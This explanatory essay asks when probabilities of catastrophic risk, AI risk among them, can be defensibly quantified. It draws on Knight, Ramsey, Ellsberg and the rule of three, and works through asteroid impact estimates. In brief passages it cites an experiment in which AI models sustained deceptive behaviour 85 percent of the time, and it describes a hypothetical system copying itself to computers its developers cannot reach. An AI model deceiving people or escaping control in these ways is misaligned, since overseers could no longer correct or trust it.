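# When a catastrophic risk can be defensibly quantified

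## Risk, uncertainty and the meaning of a probability

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is. Insurers use probabilities to set premiums, engineers use them to decide how many backup pumps a reactor needs, and governments use them to choose which disasters to prepare for. In recent years, researchers and forecasters have also estimated the probabilities of catastrophes that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. Some of these estimates come from calculations that a sceptical outsider can repeat, while others are the judgement of a well-informed person, which the outsider can do little except accept or reject.

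Suppose that astronomers track a newly found asteroid for some weeks and announce a one in a thousand chance that it will strike the Earth on a particular date. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics gave the same figure, 0.001, for the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from AI (roughly, human extinction or a collapse without recovery), while a group of people concerned about the danger gave 0.25. The asteroid figure is much easier to defend. A second observatory can measure the same object, apply the same laws of motion and arrive at nearly the same number, and further tracking will move that number towards 0 or 1. There is no agreed procedure for getting from the evidence about AI to 0.001 rather than 0.25. Economists and philosophers have argued for a century about what this difference means and whether it is a difference of kind.

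### Knight's three sources of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. He reasoned that under perfect competition, sellers include in their prices any cost that everyone can foresee, so these costs yield no profit. This holds even for chance losses, as long as their frequency is steady. A champagne producer loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting, so the price covers breakage just as it covers labour and materials. Profit therefore had to come from something that nobody could measure in advance. To isolate it, Knight sorted probability judgments by their source.

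A probability can come from calculation alone, which Knight called a priori probability. A perfect die has six faces and nothing favours any of them, so the chance of a six is one in six. Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw such a die a few hundred thousand times to find that out. Cases like this almost never arise in business.

Statistical probability comes from counting past cases. Nobody can deduce from first principles what share of a city's buildings will burn next year, but an insurer can estimate it from records of past fires. The estimate's reliability depends on how the cases are grouped. Knight mentions that American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. This comparison doesn't show how healthy the Philippines were, because the general population mixes ages and occupations with very different death rates.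 So before calculating a probability, someone has to choose the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency.

Estimates are the only option when there is no valid way to group cases. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer works out what he can and forms an opinion about the outcome. He also forms an opinion about how far to trust that judgment, which he may express as a fraction. Knight stressed that people do this all the time and act on the result. But he denied that the fraction measures anything outside the person, and called it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgment is correct.

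In his next chapter, Knight used "risk" for a chance that can be measured because we know how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for a chance that can't be measured, usually because the situation is too nearly unique to be grouped with others. He did not think the border was sharp, since nothing is absolutely unique and any event can be grouped with others if the standards are loose enough. One could ask what proportion of all factory extensions have succeeded, although Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the answer. One could also group by forecaster instead of by event, and ask how often this manufacturer has been right before. Knight thought that firms choose and pay their managers largely on that basis. Calibration, the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events occur, is a formal version of the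 same check.

Insurance mattered to Knight because it shows how pooling can turn measurable risks into a nearly fixed cost. The owner of one building faces either ruin or no loss. Among 10,000 buildings, each with an independent one-in-500 chance of burning in a given year, the expected number of fires is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, or 22 percent of the expected number. Among a million buildings, the expected number is 2,000 and the standard deviation is about 45, or 2 percent. The calculation assumes independence, but Knight noted that real fires spread, so losses tend to arrive in groups.

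It also depends on a frequency that someone can justify. An insurer has to predict total losses well enough to stay solvent. Knight added that it must also be able to argue plausibly to each customer that the premium matches that customer's real chance of loss. The insurer must make this argument publicly, to customers who have a reason to resist it.

One of Knight's own cases shows that an underwriter can profit from numbers that nobody could justify individually. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation, or guarantee the weather in places with no records. Their premiums were close to guesswork, but Knight observed that they covered the losses, because the errors of competent judges tend to cancel across many unrelated ventures. The odds at Lloyd's on the American presidential election of 1912 are another example. In August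 of that year, the price of a policy was 60 percent of the sum insured against a win for Woodrow Wilson, 30 percent for William Howard Taft and 20 percent for Theodore Roosevelt. These prices add up to 110 percent, so they cannot all be probabilities. A broker who sold equal amounts of each would keep 10 percent of the sum insured whoever won, without knowing anything about the election. Catastrophes are too few and too large for an insurer to rely on errors cancelling, which requires many bets, none of them large enough to ruin the insurer.

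John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew a similar line. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was only slightly so, and the weather moderately so. His examples of uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the date at which a new invention would become obsolete. He saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for these: "We simply do not know." Because people must decide anyway, they act as if they had made the calculation. In one respect Keynes went further than Knight, who began from insurable cases and asked what they left out. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, summarises Keynes as treating uncertainty, in varying degrees, as the general condition and quantifiable risk as a special case.

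### The subjectivist objection

Keynes had argued that many probabilities have no numerical value. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1922) mocked this in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, likening Keynes to a man who says a mountain hidden in mist has a non-numerical height because he cannot see whether it is taller or shorter than other mountains.

Ramsey's *Truth and probability* (1931) then supplied a way to measure probability. It treated a probability as a degree of belief, and a degree of belief as a disposition to act, so we can find a person's probability by offering choices. We can ask the manufacturer whether he would rather have £1,000 if the factory extension succeeds, or £1,000 if someone draws a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. If he prefers the urn, we take out some red balls and ask again. When he no longer cares which he gets, the proportion of red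 balls is his probability that the extension will succeed. The method works for any event he can describe, however unusual.

These numbers must also be consistent with one another. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to a war next year and 0.6 to no war will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if war comes, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. He will spend $1.20 and collect exactly $1. Gamblers call such a set of bets a "book", and a person can avoid it only by holding degrees of belief that obey the ordinary rules of probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached much the same view independently, and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage turned it into a general theory of choice. Anyone whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms behaves as if they assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and maximised expected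 utility.

If this is right, Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty disappears. The manufacturer does have a probability, and so does anyone who has to choose a policy on AI. Knight had already conceded much of this. He wrote that when only a single case is at issue, the difference between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct. Extinction raises a special difficulty for the method because nobody could collect on the bet. One can still ask people to compare hypothetical gambles, but nobody will ever lose a bet by answering carelessly.

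Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, attacked the claim that choices always reveal such a number. His best-known case is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody discloses. First choose between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black. Then choose between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people pick red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second. Write R, B and Y for the probabilities they assign to the three colours. The first preference requires

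R > B,

and the second requires

B + Y > R + Y, which reduces to B > R.

No assignment of probabilities is consistent with both choices. This does not depend on how much people value money or dislike losing it, because every gamble pays either $100 or nothing. These people seem to want a known chance. There are exactly 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, but the number of black balls could be anywhere from 0 to 60.

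A follower of Savage can reply that these people are making a mistake and should correct it once it is pointed out. Ellsberg answered that the behaviour is deliberate and orderly. People who choose this way do not expect the worst, but they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate. Whether that is rational remains in dispute, but either way, a probability leaves out how much we know. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most of us would give the probability of drawing red as one half for both. Someone who has counted the balls in the second urn would rightly ignore our figure for it, but could not improve our figure for the first.

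### A probability that others should accept

A person can therefore have a probability that other people need not accept. The subjectivists showed that anyone who acts consistently can be treated as having a probability, but Ramsey did not claim that consistency was enough to show that others should accept it. He regarded consistency as a "lesser logic" and distinguished it from a larger one.

The two groups in the study that Lohn cites show that consistent probability estimates can differ widely. A sceptic who gives 0.001 to an AI catastrophe and 0.999 to its absence is coherent, and so is a worried forecaster who gives 0.25 and 0.75. The rules of probability don't require either to change their estimate, and no bookmaker could offer either one a set of bets that they would accept and be certain to lose. A third party could profit by buying bets on a catastrophe cheaply from the sceptic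 and selling them at a higher price to the forecaster, but this would only exploit their disagreement.

A defensible estimate is a probability whose derivation others can inspect, approximately reproduce from the same evidence, and in principle find wrong. Knight's insurer needs such an estimate when a customer thinks the premium is too high. A defensible estimate can still be wrong, since even a careful calculation may rest on an assumption that later fails, and a hunch can turn out to be right. An estimate that isn't defensible can still be useful to the person who holds it, who may have no better basis for a decision, but it limits what that person can demand of others.

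### Randomness, ignorance and outcomes nobody can list

Risk analysts divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about the system. Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Uncertainty about which face will land up is aleatoric, and uncertainty about what is on the hidden faces is epistemic. From the faces you have seen, you might put the chance of a star at one in three. The true chance could be as low as one in six, if the hidden faces are all blank, or as high as four in six, if they all have stars. Looking at the hidden faces would tell you the true chance, but the result of each roll would still be random.

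Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance and that probability represents ignorance poorly, so he recommends separate measures of belief and plausibility. He gives the example of an experiment in which AI models kept up a deceptive behaviour 85 percent of the time. The experiment measured that frequency, but it doesn't show when a model would start to deceive in other settings or how society would respond.

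The diagnosis is right about AI, but ignorance alone does not make a probability hard to defend. A probability is hard to defend when nobody knows how far off the estimates behind it are likely to be. The asteroid's probability is also almost entirely epistemic, since very little about its path is random and astronomers just don't know its exact position and speed. But they have made such measurements many times and know how large their errors tend to be, so they can work out what range of orbits fits the observations. Knight saw a version of this point in his own examples. A strict determinist could say that it is already fixed which house will burn, and the insurer's frequencies would be no less useful.

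Assigning probabilities is harder still when analysts cannot list what might happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with drug approval. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that have already occurred, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Probabilities over a set of outcomes must add up to one, and nobody can check the sum if part of the set is missing. Analysts can add an entry for "everything else", but they have no evidence from which to estimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this problem goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, which they take to concern events that we can list but not measure. Knight did touch on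 the problem when he mentioned occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

The difficulty is smaller when a question describes an outcome clearly enough. One example is "Will more than a million people die in a single year from causes that began with an AI system?" The outcome is clear even if nobody can name all the ways it could happen. But an analyst who wants to estimate its probability by combining estimates for each of those ways needs to identify them.

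### Kinds of AI risk, and what a number is for

AI poses four kinds of risk. Misuse risk is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when an attacker uses one to design a biological weapon they could not otherwise design. Accident risk is harm from an unintended malfunction or error, where people can still correct or stop the system, as when a driverless car fails to recognise a pedestrian and hits her, and the operator takes the fleet off the road. Loss-of-control risk is harm from an AI system acting outside effective human control, where regaining control is very hard or impossible. For example, a system might copy itself to computers its developers cannot reach and keep pursuing a goal they never approved. Structural risk is harm from how AI changes incentives, institutions or relations between actors, rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. For example, two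 nuclear powers might each use AI to speed up their warning systems for fear that the other will do so first, leaving both with less time to recognise a false alarm.

Any of the four could be catastrophic, but people use that word loosely. Lohn notes that questions about AI catastrophe often don't specify how much destruction would count. A harm is catastrophic if it is too large for the people and institutions it strikes to absorb by ordinary means. Examples include mass deaths, a region left uninhabitable, the failure of a banking system and, at the extreme, human extinction. An estimate also has to state the harm and the period it refers to, because otherwise no event could count against it.

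How good a probability estimate needs to be depends on its use. Suppose that analysts can place one hazard only between one in ten million and one in 100,000 per year, and another only between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Both estimates are imprecise, since each range covers a factor of a hundred, but the second hazard still ranks above the first and deserves attention sooner. Now suppose that a law forbids any activity with a yearly chance of disaster above one in a million. The first hazard's range includes that limit, so the regulator cannot say whether the activity that creates it is legal. The losing side will have a reason to hire its own expert and contest the estimate, so an estimate used to apply a legal limit needs a derivation that opponents can reproduce.

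## Six conditions for a defensible estimate

A sceptic can check a probability most easily when the hazard meets six conditions: the events repeat, the process behind them is stable, people have recorded how often they happen, analysts can break the catastrophe into steps, nobody is adapting to defeat the safeguards, and lesser events give warning. These conditions draw on statistics, safety engineering, security analysis and research on catastrophic risk. They are a proposed checklist rather than an agreed standard, which AI risk does not yet have. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced AI models for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what the state of the art is.

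| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Repeatable events | Can analysts working separately agree on what counts as one trial and one event? |
| Stable generating mechanism | Will the process behind past events also produce future ones, at the same rate or at a rate that changes in a known way? |
| Frequency data | Are there enough recorded trials to tell the claimed probability from one that would change the decision? |
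| Decomposition | Can analysts list the main paths to the catastrophe and estimate each step, given the steps before it? |
| No adapting adversary | Would the probability stay the same if everyone who could cause the event read the estimate? |
| Observable precursors | Do lesser events on the causal path happen often enough to expose a bad estimate before the catastrophe? |

### Repeated events and a stable mechanism

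An event is repeatable if it has many similar chances to happen. For a car insurer, each year a driver spends on the road is one such chance, or trial. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which past drivers it includes, which is accurate enough for setting premiums.

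The choice matters more for an event like a Greek exit from the euro, which no country had left by 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who pointed out that analysts could still group a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. Each reference class has its own base rate, which is how often the event has occurred in that class. Analysts who agree on every historical fact could still give very different probabilities, because those facts don't determine which class is right.

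A long record helps only if the process that produced past events will also produce future ones. The process can change, as long as someone understands how. For example, engineers expect an old pump to fail more often than a new one, and they can measure the difference.

The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows that a large dataset helps little when this condition isn't met. Researchers had compiled data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, a fat-tailed distribution in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of human extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The trend holds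 over three powers of ten in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the 50 years, and over seven powers of ten that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

### What an event-free record shows

Many catastrophes have never happened, but a count of zero still limits how likely they can be. Take a dam that has stood for 80 years without failing, and assume that it had the same chance *p* of failing each year, independently of the other years. The chance of *n* years without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, such a long run of luck is improbable. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would give the run a chance below 5 percent, so the highest value they allow is the one for which

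(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the probability of an event that has not occurred in *n* trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without a death. For the dam, 80 years without a failure give a bound of 3/80, or 3.75 percent a year, so the record is compatible with a dam that would fail about once every 27 years. Showing in this way that the chance is below one in a million a year would take about 3 million years of records without a failure.

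An upper bound is not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new agent had the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's rate, although nobody had a reason to think the new agent was that dangerous. Winkler and colleagues prefer to begin with a prior, a distribution that represents what people believed before they saw the data, and they choose one whose average is the old agent's rate. Updating this prior with the data from the 167 patients gives a best estimate of 0.022 percent and an upper bound of 0.11 percent.

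This is more sensible, but only because the old agent provides a reason for the prior. Without a comparable hazard, the prior is a guess, and a short record without events does little to correct it. Winkler and colleagues found that even with priors meant to represent no information, the upper bound for the contrast agent ranged from almost zero to 1.8 percent.

The rule of three also fails if the mechanism has changed. Suppose the dam's owners raised the water level five years ago, and it has had a 10 percent chance of failing each year since. There would still be a 59 percent chance that the record showed no failures in those five years. An analyst who counted all 80 years would then reject 10 percent as far too high. But only the last five years are trials of the dam as it now operates, and five years without a failure rule out only yearly chances above 45 percent.

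Humanity's own survival is a much longer record, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use this record in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. One objection is that nobody would be here to count the years if humanity had died out, so any record we could observe would show survival. In their simplest model of this bias, correcting for it changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if a species takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop science, which they find implausible. Their bound covers only hazards that have stayed constant or become less dangerous, so it does not cover nuclear or biological warfare, which early humans did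 not face.

### Combining steps

When a catastrophe has no record of its own, analysts may still be able to estimate the steps that lead to it. Reactor engineers do this with fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into an accident. In the simplest case, the steps must all happen in order, and the probability of the catastrophe is

P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

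Forecasters can easily forget to estimate each stage's probability given that the earlier stages have happened. In 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. titotal recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. Silver later acknowledged that the estimate was far too low, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages. A candidate who survives the early stages probably has strengths that will help him in the later ones. With a 50 percent chance at the first stage and 80 percent at each of the other five, the product would have been 16 percent. Engineers face a similar problem in common-cause failure, where one event disables several safeguards at once.

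Even if analysts get the conditions right, errors in the individual estimates build up. Consider six steps, each with an estimated chance of one in ten, so that the catastrophe has a chance of one in a million. Each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives a factor of

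3^√6 ≈ 15.

The true chance is then likely to lie between about one in 15 million and one in 67,000. But if the analysts were too optimistic about every step for the same reason, nothing cancels. The factor is

3^6 = 729,

and the true chance could be as high as one in 1,400.

Errors in AI risk models are probably correlated. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so someone who underestimates the model will underestimate several steps at once. But most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. Modelling the correlations properly takes a lot of work, because six parameters have 15 pairs that might be correlated, and ten have 45.

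Estimates can differ widely even when they use the same two-step calculation. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that biosecurity would fail to contain it, yet the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Because the steps were written down, other researchers could see where to look for the source of the disagreement, but this did not resolve it.

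Analysts can also miss a whole pathway. If they find three ways for a disaster to happen, each with a one in a million chance, they will report a total of about three in a million. A fourth way with a chance of one in 10,000 would make the true total about 34 times as high, and more work on the first three would not reveal it. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may give only lower bounds on AI risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough.

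### Adversaries who adapt

Suppose 95 percent of a shop's past burglars came through the front door. Fitting a steel front door will reduce burglaries by much less than the 95 percent implied by the record if burglars switch to the back door. Storm damage doesn't raise this problem, because strengthening one side of the building doesn't make storms more likely to hit the other.

Insurers can still price burglary because thousands of burglars adapt in different ways and at different times. The total therefore changes slowly enough for insurers to adjust premiums the following year. This approach fails when a single successful attack would be a catastrophe. The few attackers capable of it can study the defences and choose the weakest point, and one change of tactics can make the whole record of past attacks irrelevant.

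Most AI risk models do not represent this kind of adaptation. According to Jackson and colleagues, the models describe one likely path of attack against one assumed set of defences. A real cyberattack may last for weeks, with each side responding to the other, and both sides' methods also change from month to month. Modellers could include these responses but would then have to estimate many more parameters, usually with very little data. The alternative is to keep the models simple and replace them often.

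### Precursors

A precursor is a smaller, observable event on the causal path to a catastrophe. Precursors can show that an estimate is wrong while there is still time to act. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends checking whether a model of a large disaster also predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones.

For example, a chemical company might claim that its plant has a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing thousands of people, because it expects a serious leak once in 100 years and expects one leak in a thousand to reach the nearby town. If the plant then has four serious leaks in 20 years, the neighbours can reject the estimate without waiting for a disaster. By the company's figures, the plant should average 0.2 leaks in that time, and the chance of four or more is about one in 17,000.

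They have learned much less about the second step. Four leaks that did not reach the town are consistent with any chance up to about 53 percent that the next one will. Precursors provide evidence only about the steps that lead to them, so an estimate needs other evidence for the steps that follow.

Near misses and other precursors are also useful only if people record them. Beard and colleagues cite the risk analyst Gordon Woo, who argues for studying near misses because historical data are likely to underrepresent very rare events. For catastrophic AI risks, Jackson and colleagues say that near misses and other precursors are poorly documented. Developers may prefer to publicise successes, and incident reports often do not show whether the attacker used AI. A short list of incidents could therefore mean that few occurred or that many went unreported.

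### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A hazard can seem to meet all six conditions when the analysts have made a mistake. Ord and colleagues ask what we should believe when a careful report gives a catastrophe a chance of one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs and A that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall chance is

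P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Ord and colleagues put the chance that the argument is flawed at one in a thousand, and the chance of the catastrophe in that case also at one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so halving or doubling the report's figure would barely change the total.

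The problem mainly affects very small probabilities. If we don't estimate how likely the catastrophe is when the argument fails, the second term could be anything from zero to one in a thousand. If a model gives 10 percent, the overall chance is then between 9.99 and 10.09 percent. If it gives one in a billion, the overall chance is between about one in a billion and one in a thousand. A flawed argument could also have overstated the danger, but correcting for that could lower the estimate by at most one in a billion, which is far less than the possible increase.

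A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

They also examine a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, noticed that the argument used the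 Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that nobody could have made the argument if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected bound was lower, at one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore still reach a correct and reassuring conclusion, so not every flaw is evidence of danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues agree that these two values usually can't be estimated accurately. A report can defend its one in a billion as a conditional figure, but the overall probability in the formula also depends on these two values, which are much closer to judgement.

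A separate argument can make the estimate depend less on that judgement. If a second argument for safety also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both will be flawed only one time in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still one in a thousand, the second term falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But if both arguments rely on the same mistaken theory, the second adds very little.

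### Which conditions can replace one another

A hazard does not have to meet all six conditions. A well-tested physical theory can take the place of frequency data, as it did for the particle accelerator, which had no record of safe operation before it started. Cosmic rays had been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, often with more energy than any accelerator could produce. Physics explains both why those collisions are relevant and why the comparison is imperfect. The fragments of a head-on collision in an accelerator can move more slowly, which gives them more time to react with other matter. The safety analysis therefore used collisions between cosmic rays in open space. The estimate still depended on repetition, because the theory had been tested in many earlier experiments.

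Analysts can likewise use data on precursors when the catastrophe itself has never happened, as long as they have another way to estimate the remaining steps from precursor to catastrophe. Decomposing the risk makes this possible because each step can be estimated from a different kind of evidence. But decomposition does not create evidence, and if the estimate for every step is a guess, the overall estimate is also a guess.

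A defensible estimate requires a stable mechanism, or at least an understanding of how the mechanism is changing. More records of the old process or its precursors cannot make up for the lack of this. An adapting adversary is the hardest case because he can change his methods to target the safeguard that made the estimate low. Analysts can sometimes get around this problem by finding a step that no attacker can avoid. For instance, every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, so a limit on the supply also limits the number of bombs.

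*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) suggests that demands for well-grounded probabilities can be unrealistic. It compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgements because they cannot postpone the decision. This is a good argument for acting without a defensible estimate, but it does not make the estimate defensible. The *Challenger* engineers also had evidence of a precursor, because seals in the booster rockets had come back damaged from earlier flights and anyone at the space agency could examine them.

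A simple way to check an estimate is to ask how the forecaster arrived at it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic. Inductive estimates come from past frequencies, deductive ones from a reliable model of the world, and subjective ones from the forecaster's judgement. These closely match Knight's statistical probabilities, a priori probabilities and estimates, respectively. A forecaster using induction has to show that the events repeat, the mechanism is stable and there are enough data, while one using deduction has to defend a theory or a complete set of steps. Many good estimates combine induction and deduction.

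For a subjective estimate, the sceptic can examine only the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such an estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, even if the forecaster doesn't have to explain it, and this is partly why they reject policy based on forecasts of extinction from AI. A track record is evidence, but it is frequency data about the forecaster, so the same conditions apply to it. Success in predicting elections does not by itself show skill at predicting catastrophes. And showing with 95 percent confidence that events a forecaster rates at one in a thousand are no more common than that would require about 3,000 such forecasts in which the event never happened.

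## Asteroid impacts: extrapolation from a stable physical process

Astronomers estimate both how often asteroids of a given size strike the Earth and the chance that a particular asteroid will strike on a particular date. Although nobody has seen a kilometre-wide asteroid hit the Earth, both estimates combine observation with well-tested physics. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities for asteroid impacts but reject those people give for extinction from AI.

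### How often asteroids of each size hit

Estimating the long-run impact rate starts with counting the asteroids whose orbits bring them near the Earth. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) uses the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, which detected more than 15,000 such objects between 2013 and 2022. Any survey misses many asteroids, especially small and faint ones, so the paper simulates asteroids on many different orbits to calculate what share the survey would have detected. If the survey would have detected one in ten of some type, the true number is about ten times the number found. A small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one, so *NEOMOD 3* converts brightness into size using infrared measurements of 428 objects, which show how common pale and dark surfaces are.

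A recent estimate is that there are 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects wider than 1 km and 20,000 ± 2,000 wider than 140 metres. Their orbits imply that an object wider than 1 km hits the Earth about every 640,000 years, and one wider than 140 metres about every 20,000 years. The error of 60 is only 7 percent of the count, but such margins can be too narrow. A 2011 estimate for objects wider than 1 km was 981 ± 19, and the new figure is lower by about eight times that margin. Even so, the two counts differ by less than a fifth, which would hardly change any decision.

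These two intervals give a simple relation between size and frequency. An asteroid 1 km wide is 7.1 times as wide as one of 140 metres, and impacts of that size are 32 times rarer. If the same pattern holds at other sizes, the average interval in years between impacts by bodies wider than *D* kilometres is

*T* ≈ 640,000 × *D*^1.76.

For a 60-metre asteroid, this gives about 4,500 years. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) gives about 5,000 years for an asteroid of roughly that size.

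Craters and fireballs provide a check that doesn't depend on telescope surveys. According to *Small Near-Earth Asteroids as a Source of Meteorites* (2015), impact rates estimated from small lunar craters agree well with the telescope counts. Fireball records agree much less well. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (Chow and Brown, 2025) lists 14 bodies wider than 7.5 metres that US government sensors recorded entering the atmosphere over 30 years. That is about one every two years, whereas telescope counts imply one every 20 to 40 years. If the telescope counts were right, the chance of seeing 14 or more in 30 years would be less than one in a billion.

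Chow and Brown think that errors in the measured energy or brightness are unlikely to explain the gap. They also looked for signs that a larger asteroid had broken up near a planet and left fragments on similar orbits, but found no evidence of a recent break-up and only weak evidence of an older one. The cause of the gap was still unclear when they wrote. Their result is a reason for some caution about the rate for 50-metre asteroids, and an error of a factor of two or three in that rate would not be surprising.

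The formula also fails for bodies wider than 7.5 metres. It gives one impact about every 120 years, which is three to six times too long even by the telescope counts. Extended to 10 km, it gives one impact every 37 million years, and an error of a factor of six in either direction would put the interval between 6 million and 220 million years. The geological record makes the lower part of this range unlikely. The last known impact on that scale, which left the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, happened about 66 million years ago, so by the rule of three the average interval is unlikely to be below 22 million years. The fact that people are here to read this record could bias it, as with the record of human survival. The telescope counts avoid that bias because they describe asteroids that are in orbit now.

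| Diameter | Average interval between impacts | Chance per century | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50–60 m | About 5,000 years | 1 in 50 | Possibly a factor of two or three, given the mismatch with fireballs |
| Over 1 km | About 640,000 years | 1 in 6,400 | About 7 percent from the count, plus any error in the model |
| Over 10 km | Very roughly 40 million years | 1 in 400,000 | Extrapolated, with a plausible range of 22 million to 220 million years |

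### The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth

Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth instead of relying on the average for its size. A survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and a group in Italy, soon calculated a chance of about 0.05 percent that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

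Each observation gives the asteroid's position in the sky with a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. In the most direct version of the calculation, astronomers draw thousands of these orbits at random, favouring those that fit best, and follow each one forward under gravity. The share that hits the Earth is the probability of impact. The possible positions of 2024 YR4 in 2032 formed a long, thin strip, because astronomers knew the plane of its orbit well but were less sure how far along the orbit it would be. The planetary scientist Richard Binzel, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, compared the strip to a single piece of fettuccine with the Earth underneath it.

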